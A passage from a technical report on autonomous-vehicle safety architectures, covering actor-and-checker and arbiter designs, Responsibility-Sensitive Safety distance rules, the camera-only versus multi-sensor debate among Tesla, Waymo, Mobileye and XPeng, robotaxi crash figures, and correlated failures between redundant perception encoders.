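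NVIDIA's certificate covers Halos Core, the operating system beneath the driving software. Halos Core isolates safety-critical programs from each other, so that a crash in one cannot reach the vehicle controls. This helps against malfunctions, but a program can run exactly on time on an ASIL D operating system and still miss a pedestrian. NVIDIA also describes its conventional perception and planning stack as "safety-certified", without giving a level. Elektrobit (2026) announced that Mobileye Drive would use Elektrobit's version of Linux, which an outside assessor had found suitable for ASIL B. That assessment also concerns the operating system.

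Under ISO 26262, the logic that switches between primary and fallback in Mobileye's design keeps the full ASIL of the safety goal because it is a shared element. This is feasible because the logic is short. A high rating is harder to achieve for the guardian, which has to perceive the road. BMW read the standard strictly and kept every perception channel at the original ASIL. On that reading, Mobileye could not give its three systems lower ratings merely because there are three of them.

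In NVIDIA's design, the high ASIL applies to the guardrails, the conventional stack and the evaluator that chooses between the stacks. If that evaluator relies on a confidence score from the learned model, the score becomes safety-critical too. For Waymo, the rating would apply to the validation layer, including any learned components it needs to recognise a dangerous plan.

### Where the checker gets its view of the road

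The most serious objection to the actor-and-checker pattern is that a checker cannot both perceive well and be simple enough to verify. The same trade-off applies to the safety evaluator in *HySAFE-AI*.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the main controller should have to supply evidence, called a certificate, that its plan is safe, and that a small monitor should check the certificate. According to MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where the project was developed, finding a solution takes much more work than checking one, and the project relies on this difference. For instance, checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving it.

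To continue along a lane, the controller might submit a selection of LiDAR readings from the space ahead. The monitor would confirm that the readings came from the LiDAR, that the gaps between them are too narrow to hide a pedestrian, and that none of them lies within the stopping distance. It wouldn't need to recognise a pedestrian. The monitor, the sensor hardware and the low-level controls then form a small trusted base, and engineers don't need to trust the neural network.

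The method makes the car more dependent on its sensors. In fog, or in front of a dark surface that returns few pulses, the controller may be unable to assemble a certificate even though the lane is clear, and the car then brakes unnecessarily. If the LiDAR fails completely, the controller cannot produce any certificates of this kind. A fail-operational car would need another kind, based on radar or cameras, but camera evidence is harder to check because its distances are only estimates.

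### When the arbiter chooses wrongly

An arbiter adds a decision that can itself go wrong. It may hand control to a fallback that is worse than the primary, keep switching between two plans, or react too late. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* warns that handover and voting logic has its own failure modes, and that research on safety algorithms usually gives them too little attention.

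*The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several architectures in simulation, including a single channel, a monitor-actuator pair, and the shell itself, which selects between two or three channels. The tests introduced functional insufficiencies, such as a wrong prediction of how another vehicle would move. When the same kind of weakness affected the first two channels together, all the designs with only those two channels had more collisions, though they still avoided collisions in two of the seven tests. Adding a third channel to the shell, even one with limited abilities, clearly improved how often the car could continue driving.

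This result is stronger evidence for adding a third view of the road than for any particular arbiter. If two channels share an error, an arbiter has no correct answer to select. If only one is wrong, the arbiter must still identify which, and confidence scores are a poor guide when the faulty channel reports high confidence. PGF uses a separate guardian system instead of relying on these scores, but it then depends on the guardian's perception.

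### Unnecessary stops

A cautious checker can also make the car less useful. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*, a car that brakes whenever any of three sensors signals it to brakes unnecessarily three times as often. Mobileye prefers PGF to a worst-case rule for this reason.

*SafetyNet* (2021) measured the trade-off for a learned planner with a fallback layer. The layer replaced a planned path if it left the drivable surface, required impossible steering or would hit another road user at their predicted position. In simulation, it reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but overly passive driving rose by 29.5%. The extra caution did not make the ride rougher, as uncomfortable braking fell by 92%. These simple checks brought large benefits, but they address planning errors rather than perception errors.

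How often a checker intervenes depends on its assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules that Mobileye uses to constrain its driving decisions. In its widely used form, the minimum distance to the car in front is:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

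Here vᵣ is the rear car's speed, v_f is the front car's speed and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at rate a throughout its reaction time and then brakes at only rate b, while the front car brakes as hard as possible, at rate B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

If both cars travel at 50 km/h, the reaction time is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 23 metres. Raising b, the rear car's assumed braking, to 8 m/s² reduces the minimum to 9 metres. A driver who stays one second behind leaves 14 metres, which is enough only under the second assumption.

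Mobileye treats this choice as a matter for regulators. It distinguishes perception errors, which are factual mistakes such as missing a pedestrian, from driving decisions, where people may reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept. RSS makes the accepted risk explicit, but its guarantee that the car will not cause a collision holds only if perception is correct and other road users behave within its assumptions.

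In the simulations in *The Safety Shell*, a system that enforced safety through RSS limits could not keep driving in any test where an object remained ahead. It also braked at 8 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop. The three-channel shell needed to brake that hard in only one test, and only at speeds above 10 metres per second. An arbiter can respond more gently because it has an alternative plan, while a checker can only restrict the original one.

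### Keeping weak evidence

Late fusion also loses weak evidence. In the earlier example of a pedestrian in the rain, no single sensor's signal was strong enough to report anyone, although the three signals together made a pedestrian likely. PGF does not solve this, because even if the radar guardian rejects the camera's report of a clear road, the LiDAR fallback reports the same thing.

Using a fused model as the primary would not necessarily help either. It would correctly command braking, but a guardian that relied on radar alone might reject the command. A LiDAR fallback would then keep the car moving, and the benefit of fusion would be lost.

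Waymo's arrangement avoids this conflict. Its fused encoder can add up weak evidence, and the validation layer blocks only plans that break a limit or risk a collision, so a plan to slow down for a faintly detected pedestrian would normally pass. Fusion inside the model is therefore compatible with a check outside it, provided the check can veto dangerous actions without requiring every sensor to confirm the reason for a cautious one.

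A safety layer that checks mainly for dangerous paths offers weaker protection against false alarms. If the fused model reacts to a ghost target and brakes on a clear motorway, the layer may not stop it. A veto also cannot keep the car moving safely when the fused model stops working. The car then needs a system outside the model that can still perceive, steer and brake, such as Mobileye's fallback or NVIDIA's conventional stack.

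## The case for cameras alone

Waymo, Mobileye and the Munich group disagree about where a car should combine its sensor data, but they all want more than one type of sensor. Tesla uses cameras alone. It announced in May 2021 that it would remove radar from its US-built Model 3 and Model Y (IEEE Spectrum, *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*). It dropped its ultrasonic sensors a year later. Its robotaxis, which began operating in Austin in 2025, have neither radar nor LiDAR.

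The Chinese carmaker XPeng has made a similar choice for its robotaxi, which went into production in Guangzhou in May 2026 without LiDAR or high-definition maps (Kamel, 2026, *XPENG Begins Mass Production Of Robotaxi In China*). An end-to-end model running on four of XPeng's own chips turns the camera images into driving decisions, with a claimed response time of under 80 milliseconds.

### Whether cameras collect enough information

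People drive by sight, so images must contain enough information for driving at a human level. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads AI at Tesla, argues that cameras already supply enough information and that the difficulty is extracting it. He told a conference in January 2026 that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", according to New India Abroad. In the terms of the Munich proposal, he claims that camera images alone have sufficient mutual information with what the task requires.

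Waymo's recent trouble on freeways lends this some support. In November 2026 California barred its cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market. The Bulgarian newspaper Sega reports that three Waymo cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Construction equipment and police cars are large, solid objects that cameras, LiDAR and radar all detect well. It is more likely that the software misunderstood what it detected, and a fourth type of sensor would not have corrected that.

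Elluswamy's claim is weaker for distance. Two overlapping cameras can measure distance by triangulation, because a near object shifts more between the two images than a far one. If the cameras are a distance B apart, the focal length is f pixels and the software measures the shift to within Δs pixels, the error at distance Z is roughly:

ΔZ ≈ Z² × Δs / (f × B)

With two cameras 10 centimetres apart, a focal length of 1,500 pixels and the shift between their images measured to a quarter of a pixel, the error in distance is 0.7 metres at 20 metres and 11 metres at 80 metres. A network can do better by using other cues, such as the usual size of a car or how the scene changes as the camera moves. The LiDAR on the *nuScenes* cars measured distance to within 2 centimetres.

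The claim fails where too little light from an object reaches the camera, because even a better network cannot detect a pedestrian if the image contains no trace of them. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, showed such cases in a talk covered in Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). In a dust storm in Phoenix, the camera image showed almost nothing while the LiDAR detected a pedestrian at the roadside. In another case, children chased dogs across an unlit street.

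Dolgov accepts the comparison with human drivers and calls cameras a reasonable choice for driver assistance, or for a car that only has to roughly match people. But people also crash in darkness and fog, and Waymo aims to be much safer than they are. With weak sensors, he said, the safety curve "flattens out way too early". Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much effort as the one before, so fast early progress does not show that a design will become reliable enough for a driverless car.

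A camera-only car can still drive safely in poor visibility if it slows down, as a careful driver would. The car in the earlier braking example needs 30 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If fog limits its view to 15 metres, it must drive no faster than about 31 km/h. Poor visibility then makes the journey slower, or impossible in the worst weather, instead of causing a collision.

Slowing down works for fog that the car detects in time. Low sun at the end of a tunnel can blind the forward cameras while the car is at full speed, and the car then covers those 30 metres without a usable view. Slowing down also requires the software to detect that the image has degraded, and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), is investigating this ability in Tesla's supervised system.

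### When sensors disagree

Elon Musk argues that extra sensors make cars less safe. In August 2025 the head of Uber said that all of its partners combined cameras, radar and LiDAR, and that he thought this was the right solution. Musk replied that LiDAR and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention", according to Teslarati. If they disagree with the cameras, he asked, "which one wins?" He added that Tesla had turned off its radars to improve safety, and that contention was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Futurism points out that Waymo was already testing on highways in Phoenix, with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo later sold freeway rides in five areas before the November suspension.

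Disagreement between sensors is useful information. Suppose that camera software and LiDAR software are each wrong about whether an obstacle is ahead in one scene out of 1,000, and that their errors are independent. In a million scenes, the camera is wrong 1,000 times, and the LiDAR is right in 999 of those. The LiDAR is wrong in another 999 scenes where the camera is right. The two therefore disagree in 1,998 scenes, or 0.2%, which include all but one of the camera's errors. A car that slows down whenever they disagree has a chance to avoid the consequences of nearly all those errors, whereas a camera-only car has no second reading to flag them.

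Musk's argument is stronger when the second sensor is poor. If a radar is wrong in one scene out of 50, it disagrees with the camera about 21,000 times in a million scenes, and the camera is at fault in fewer than 1,000 of them. A car that braked at every disagreement would brake needlessly about 20 times for each real camera error. Tesla may therefore have had a sound reason to stop using the radar it had in 2021, although Electrek (2025) reports that its engineers tried to persuade Musk to keep it. That reason does not apply to a LiDAR or a newer radar that makes few errors.

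A fused model doesn't have to choose one sensor over another, because it weighs the evidence from all of them together, but it can weigh that evidence badly. In the earlier attention example, a corrupted LiDAR token made an obstacle 20 metres away appear to be 50 metres away, and a car with only a camera would have estimated the distance more accurately. The danger Musk describes is therefore real when a sensor fails unnoticed, but detecting and masking the faulty sensor would remove that danger, and the car could keep using its other sensors.

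### Cheaper cars and more data

Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* expects the choice of sensors to affect how quickly each company can expand, because serving the American market would take millions of robotaxis and cameras cost less than LiDAR. In November 2026 Tesla opened invitation-only orders for the Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, at $29,990, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Electrek has heard that a car with all its sensors costs Waymo close to $60,000. The gap is only a rough guide, because it compares a selling price with a rumoured cost. Dolgov replies that each of Waymo's six hardware generations has been much cheaper than the last, and that a bet against LiDAR based on today's prices will soon be out of date.

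Because cameras are cheap, a carmaker can also fit them to every car it sells and learn from its customers' driving. About 1.7 million people pay for Tesla's supervised driving software, according to Fakti.bg's *Musk announces new timelines for robotaxis, Optimus humanoid and Tesla chips*. If each used it for 10 miles a day, the fleet would take about 16 days to match the 271 million miles that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. A fleet of that size will encounter rare events, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, far more often than a few thousand robotaxis will.

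The data are limited as safety evidence because, while a person supervises, a near miss usually ends with that person braking, and the record doesn't show what the car would have done. More images taken into low sun will teach a network to recognise glare, but not to locate a pedestrian whom the glare hides completely. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo calls the attempt to develop a driver-assistance product into a driverless one a "false summit".

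### Redundancy with one type of sensor

A camera-only car can still have several kinds of redundancy, including overlap between cameras. Tesla's current Model Y has eight exterior cameras with partly overlapping views, so if one breaks, its neighbours still cover part of its view. The latest Waymo design has 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars, according to Edmunds' *American Autonomy*, so it has more overlap even among its cameras.

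Like a duplicate LiDAR, an overlapping camera helps with random hardware failures but less with failures that have a shared cause. Tesla's main forward cameras sit together behind the windscreen, where one splash of mud may cover both and low sun ahead shines into both. The side cameras may still deliver clear images, but not of the road ahead. Cameras of the same model can also share a manufacturing defect. If a single network interprets all the images, it will miss any type of obstacle it has never learned to recognise, whichever camera captures it.

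Waymo's cars can use another type of sensor in such cases. Dolgov showed a car that had caught a tree branch its wipers could not remove. It used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot.

Carmakers can duplicate computers and power supplies whichever sensors they use. Tesla's 2019 driving computer had two chips with separate power supplies. XPeng has four chips, but these provide redundancy only if the remaining ones can run the model after one fails. The cameras also need to be split between power supplies. According to Edmunds, Lucid splits the several types of sensor in its Gravity this way, so that if one supply fails, the sensors on the other still cover enough of the surroundings for the car to pull over.

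Steering redundancy is less certain. Tesla's Cybertruck has two steering motors, and Edmunds expects the Cybercab to have a similar system but says the older Models S, 3, X and Y lack one. Tesla uses Model Ys as driverless taxis and publishes little about how they would steer after a fault.

The network's memory covers short gaps in camera input. If the network located a parked lorry before the sun blinded the cameras, it can keep the lorry in its description of the scene and steer around it. Memory doesn't help with a cyclist who first appears while the cameras are blinded. Tesla's staff, who move stuck vehicles remotely, are another fallback, but they presumably depend on the same cameras to see the road.

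### Driverless fleets at the end of 2026

Tesla has operated without anyone in the car since January 2026, starting with a handful of vehicles in Austin. By July it had driven 380,000 miles this way, which Electrek dismissed as "basically a demo". At the annual meeting on 3 December, Musk put the total at over 10 million driverless miles, with more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas, according to *Tesla Aktie nach der Hauptversammlung*. Tesla had announced the same milestone a day earlier, and Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the figure included supervised miles.

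| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor types | Cameras | Cameras, LiDAR, radar |
| Driverless service | Eight cities in Texas and Florida | 15 US markets |
| Vehicles | Over 1,300 in the whole fleet | About 4,000 |
| Driverless miles | Over 10 million by December | Over 271 million by June |
| Freeway rides | Not yet offered | Suspended in November |

The Waymo figures come from Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) and *En video* (2026), and from Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* also reports over 500,000 paid rides a week. Tesla's robotaxis in California still have safety drivers.

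XPeng is further behind. Monika (2026) reports in *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou* that the company received approval in October 2026 for demonstration rides throughout the city. Passengers need an invitation code, and Schock (2026) writes in *Xpeng Yoyo* that XPeng does not plan to remove the safety driver before 2027. Of these camera-only services, therefore, only Tesla's already runs without a driver.

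### What the crash figures can show

News reports early in 2026 that put the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at four to eight times the human rate compared different kinds of crash. According to EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026), the human figure of one crash per 500,000 miles covers only crashes reported to the police, while Tesla's reports included minor bumps. With unreported bumps added, people crash about once per 200,000 miles, and Tesla's rate was still about 3.5 times as high. The record also covered few miles, and most of the cars had a safety monitor on board.

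Tesla's own safety report, which Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes, covers 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October. It lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It also estimates how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. If crashes occur independently and the expected number is λ, the probability of having none is e^(−λ):

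| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Chance that they would also have had none |
|---|---|---|
| With injuries | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| With an airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| With a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 59% |
| With injuries, in rain | 0.33 | 72% |

The last row applies Tesla's overall injury estimate to the 113,000 miles that its cars drove in rain. If Tesla's estimates count the same kinds of crash as its own record, luck is a poor explanation for the absence of injuries overall, and the cars did better than human drivers on these routes. The record is far too short to show this for pedestrians or for rain, and a second type of sensor should matter most in rain. The record also does not cover driverless travel at freeway speed.

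Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. These percentages can't be compared with Tesla's count of zero injuries, because Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. It therefore left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. Waymo counts crashes with a reported injury regardless of fault.

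Tesla's record would be too short to rank it against Waymo even if their definitions matched. About two thirds of Tesla's miles were in Austin, where Waymo had 0.63 injury crashes per million miles in an earlier set of figures, compared with 3.30 for human drivers. At Waymo's rate, Tesla would have had about two injury crashes on average in 3.1 million miles, with about a one-in-seven chance of having none.

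A longer record would allow a comparison of the two companies but not of their sensors alone, because Waymo also has detailed maps, a separate validation layer and many more years of driverless operation, and the two fleets drive at different speeds in different places. To measure what LiDAR and radar contribute, engineers would have to run the same car over the same scenes with and without them, retraining the software each time. Waymo has published no figures to support its claim that its models perceive less without all three sensor types, and Tesla has published none to support Musk's claim that its cars became safer without radar.

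## Whether the sensor encoders are independent

A second sensor protects the car only if it keeps working when the first one fails. Kirchner and colleagues claim that their separate encoders provide "verifiable independence between signal paths", but they leave the verification method to future work. Even slight dependence between the paths removes most of the calculated benefit of redundancy.

### What independence is worth

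Suppose a camera channel and a LiDAR channel each fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours (10⁻⁴ per hour), and either one alone can keep the car safe. If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes this calculation for a camera subsystem and a radar-LiDAR subsystem and gets one joint failure in 100 million hours.

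Suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. These shared causes alone produce joint failures at a rate of 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, a hundred times the independent rate. Halving the other 99% of failures would hardly change the total joint failure rate.

The calculation assumes constant failure rates, so it treats a channel as no more likely to fail in fog than in sunshine. It also counts any two failures in the same hour as simultaneous. Failures that last only a second overlap far less often, while a fault that nobody notices for 100 hours leaves much more time for another to occur.

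Independence also determines how much testing a manufacturer needs. As before, the number of failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the failure rate. That is 3 × 10⁴ hours for each channel, but 3 × 10⁸ hours for the complete system. A hundred test cars that each drive ten hours a day would reach the first total in a month and the second in about 820 years.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for the cases in between. If each channel fails with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), then:

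p_system ≈ ρp + p²

With p at 10⁻⁴, a correlation of only 0.01 gives a joint failure probability of about 10⁻⁶, as in the example of shared causes. The p² term dominates only if the correlation is below about 10⁻⁴. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that demonstrating such a low correlation takes about as much data as testing the complete system, so it doesn't reduce the amount of data the manufacturer has to collect.

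*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) had reached the same conclusion about redundant programs for aircraft and other critical systems. If a system with voting must fail less than once in a billion hours, any two of its programs must also fail together less often than that, and testers would have to demonstrate this joint rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways to reduce test driving and found none that could fully replace it. A claim of near-perfect independence therefore has to rest largely on analysis of the design.

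### Shared causes in the Munich design

For the camera and LiDAR encoders of the Munich design, a dependent-failure analysis has to cover a long list of shared elements:

| Shared element | What it does to independence | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Training and loss | Each encoder adapts to the other and may be weak alone | Separate training |
| Labels | Both encoders learn to ignore what annotators overlooked | Separate datasets and annotators |
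| Pretrained model | Both encoders inherit the same gaps | Different pretraining for each |
| Calibration | One wrong angle misaligns the two sensors' data | Continuous calibration checks |
| Clock | A timing error misplaces moving objects | Clocks that check each other |
| Power and computer | One outage stops both encoders | Separate supplies and computers |
| Weather | Fog weakens camera and LiDAR together | A radar path |
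| Fusion network | An error here affects the output even if both encoders are right | A complete path outside the model |

Kirchner and colleagues do not specify a training scheme. If developers train the whole model at once, they adjust both encoders to reduce a single measure of error, called the loss. This can cause modality dominance, in which the camera encoder learns little about depth. *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* compares three versions of *Cross Modal Transformer*. When one sensor was missing, the version trained on both sensors did worse than a version trained only on the remaining one. Even if the encoders exchange no data before fusion, each one's ability depends on what the other supplied during training. Modality dropout reduces this dependence.

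Labels can cause both encoders to miss the same objects. If annotators leave people lying on the road unmarked, training penalises the model for detecting them, whichever sensor provides the evidence, and both encoders learn to treat them as background. Encoders that start from the same pretrained model may also share its weaknesses.

Calibration errors can make sensor fusion fail even when both sensors work perfectly. If the stored angle between camera and LiDAR is wrong by one degree, a LiDAR point 50 metres away is placed 0.9 metres from its true position. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, this shifts the point by 26 pixels in the image, where a pedestrian half a metre wide covers only 15. The LiDAR points therefore miss the pedestrian. Possenti and colleagues cite studies of calibration drift caused by temperature in both LiDAR and radar, so heat can affect two sensors that work on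 different physical principles. Timing errors also misplace objects. A delay of a tenth of a second between the sensors causes an error of 1.4 metres when the car is travelling at 50 km/h.

The shared weakness in the weather row is harder to remove. Radar copes better with fog, but it shares other weaknesses with LiDAR. For example, Werling and colleagues note that the software for both sensors sometimes has difficulty separating a stationary object from the background. They conclude that technical measures can often deal with shared hardware and software faults, whereas using different sensing principles only reduces shared performance limits. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) uses the term "incomplete multisensor redundancy" for sensors that each preserve a different part of the required information. It recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions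 it covers rather than by the number of sensors.

Even perfectly independent encoders would leave the last row of the table unchanged, because all their features pass through one fusion network. A chip fault or a learned error in that network can corrupt the output. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore class a single network that fuses all the sensors as a design that only direct testing can validate. At the failure rates above, that testing would take the full 3 × 10⁸ hours.

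### One encoder for two sensors

In the implementation that Kirchner and colleagues sketch, one Vision Transformer processes both the camera image and the LiDAR points projected onto it, whereas their general architecture has separate encoders. If this shared encoder has learned to overlook a type of obstacle, it may do so in both kinds of data. Attention also mixes the tokens inside the encoder, so glare in the camera image can change the features that come from LiDAR. The projection needs only the stored calibration, not a working camera, and a suitably trained model might still drive on the depth map alone. However, the projection discards any LiDAR points outside the camera's field of view. The claim of independent signal paths therefore fits the general architecture much better than this implementation.

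Kirchner and colleagues also list depth maps that a network computes from camera images as a modality. Such a map is not a second sensor. If X is the image, g(X) the depth map and Y what the driving task requires, then:

I(Y; X, g(X)) = I(Y; X)

The image and the depth map together contain exactly as much information about Y as the image alone, whatever network computes g. That network may contain useful general knowledge, such as the usual size of a car, and may make depth easier for later layers to use. But if mud covers the lens, both the image and the depth map fail.

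### Separate teams, shared mistakes

Separate development does not ensure independence either, as earlier work on conventional software showed. In the 1980s, many assumed that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random cases.

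The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the numbers have limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, possibly because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

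The experiment covered one small program written by students, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. They concluded that redundant programs may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that they are useless. Proponents of the method criticised the work. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* again described the experiment as a test of statistical independence, which is only one aspect of the method.

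### How often neural networks fail together

Gottschalk and colleagues ran a similar test on pairs of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. When the two networks had the same training data, the correlation between their errors was about 0.71 on letters and 0.74 on photographs. Separate training data reduced the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the architecture or how the starting weights were set made almost no difference.

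Mildly penalising the networks for making the same mistakes reduced the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

Networks given different inputs had less correlated errors. Five networks that each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle had an average error correlation of about 0.24. Cameras and LiDAR differ more than two viewing angles do, so their errors might be even less correlated. But even the lowest correlation in these experiments would reduce the required test data by a factor of ten at most.

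In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied larger encoders on medical images. They kept the weights of 11 publicly available encoders fixed and trained small output layers on each to outline structures such as polyps and brain tumours. Output layers on the same or closely related encoders did well and badly on the same images, with average correlations of 0.87 to 0.96 across five tasks. For other pairs, the averages were 0.23 to 0.68. Decoders that share an encoder are therefore poor checks on each other, which casts doubt on using one decoder of a fused driving model to check another.

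To express the loss of redundancy, Choi and colleagues calculate an effective number of models:

M_eff = M / [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

M is the actual number of encoders, and ρ is the average correlation between their failures. Four different encoders were equivalent to only 1.56 to 2.92 independent ones on average, depending on the task. All the encoders received the same images, and "failure" meant roughly the worst third of results, so the figures do not apply directly to a camera and a LiDAR that rarely fail.

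Shared training material is a recurring cause of correlated errors. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found substantial error correlations, especially between models with similar algorithms, the same training data or the same foundation model. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, even after correcting for chance agreement. Nobody has established whether driving models follow the same trend.

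### Camera and LiDAR on the same objects

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector, each a separate network, over the same *nuScenes* scenes and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 objects. In the table below, the fourth column is the product of the two miss rates, and the last is the correlation between misses, calculated from the same counts.

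| Distance | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |

The second sensor clearly helps. Within 10 metres, the LiDAR detector found 72% of the objects that the camera detector missed, though it would have found 84% if the two detectors' errors were independent. *VaLID* (2024), which presents a method for combining the two kinds of detector, also found that each often detects objects the other misses.

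The miss rates are much higher than a car's would be in practice. Each detector had to find the object and place its box accurately in one pass, while a car tracks objects over time and gets many chances to detect them. The count also includes partly hidden objects. Some of the overlap comes from objects that neither sensor had a clear view of, and some may come from shared labels, since both networks were trained on *nuScenes*. Cao and colleagues did not separate the results by weather or light, and shared failures might be more common in some conditions.

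### Measuring independence

Redundancy requires both encoders to carry information about the scene but make their errors independently. Comparing their feature vectors directly would not settle whether they do, because encoders that describe the same pedestrian should have related features even if their errors are independent.

A developer could measure this by freezing the two encoders and training a small detector on each, much as Choi and colleagues did. Running both detectors on the same scenes would show how often they miss the same objects. The developer could then corrupt one sensor's data and check whether the other detector's errors change. Possenti and colleagues have released software for such tests, with 94 routines that simulate camera, LiDAR and radar faults at four severity levels. These tests would measure only the encoders, and the fusion network might still handle their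 features badly.

The choice of measure also matters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a factor c, defined so that the chance of a joint failure is at most c times the product of the individual chances:

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

If failures are independent, the joint miss rate equals the product of the individual miss rates, and their ratio, c, is 1. In the data of Cao and colleagues, the measured c rises from 1.2 beyond 50 metres to 1.8 within 10 metres, while the correlation between errors falls from 0.51 to 0.16. The lower correlation makes the nearby errors look more independent, although multiplying the miss rates underestimates the joint misses by a larger factor there.

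The difference becomes extreme when failures are rare. Suppose that each sensor misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in fog, that 1% of encounters happen in fog, and that the misses are independent within each kind of weather:

- The average miss rate of each sensor is 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴.
- If the misses were independent overall, both sensors would miss the same pedestrian at a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸.
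- The actual joint rate is 0.99 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

Joint misses are 25 times as frequent as they would be if the encoders were independent, even though the correlation is only about 0.005, which most people would regard as negligible. A test with 100,000 encounters would probably contain no joint miss.

Dividing the data by weather would reveal the problem if the engineers know which conditions matter. Werling and colleagues do this with Bayesian networks, diagrams of probabilities that link conditions such as the type of obstacle to each sensor's performance. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) applies a similar method to two redundant sensors, with occlusion and traffic density among the conditions. Both methods can represent a shared cause that someone has identified, but neither guarantees that every shared cause has been identified.

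Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect c to stay small because sensors fail in different ways. In bad weather, a camera may miss an object, while LiDAR may detect one that isn't there because airborne particles reflect its pulses. This is plausible for some conditions, but fog also weakens the LiDAR return from a real pedestrian, so both sensors can miss that person. If c were 100, as in the example where 1% of failures share a cause, each subsystem would need about ten times as many test hours to support the same claim.

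Two networks may be most likely to make the same errors when they are most confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted images by how uncertain two networks were and found that the errors on the least uncertain images coincided almost perfectly. Wrong labels in the test data could account for some of this overlap, but the result still suggests that a car cannot rely on a second network to disagree when the first is confidently wrong.

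### Separately trained, frozen encoders

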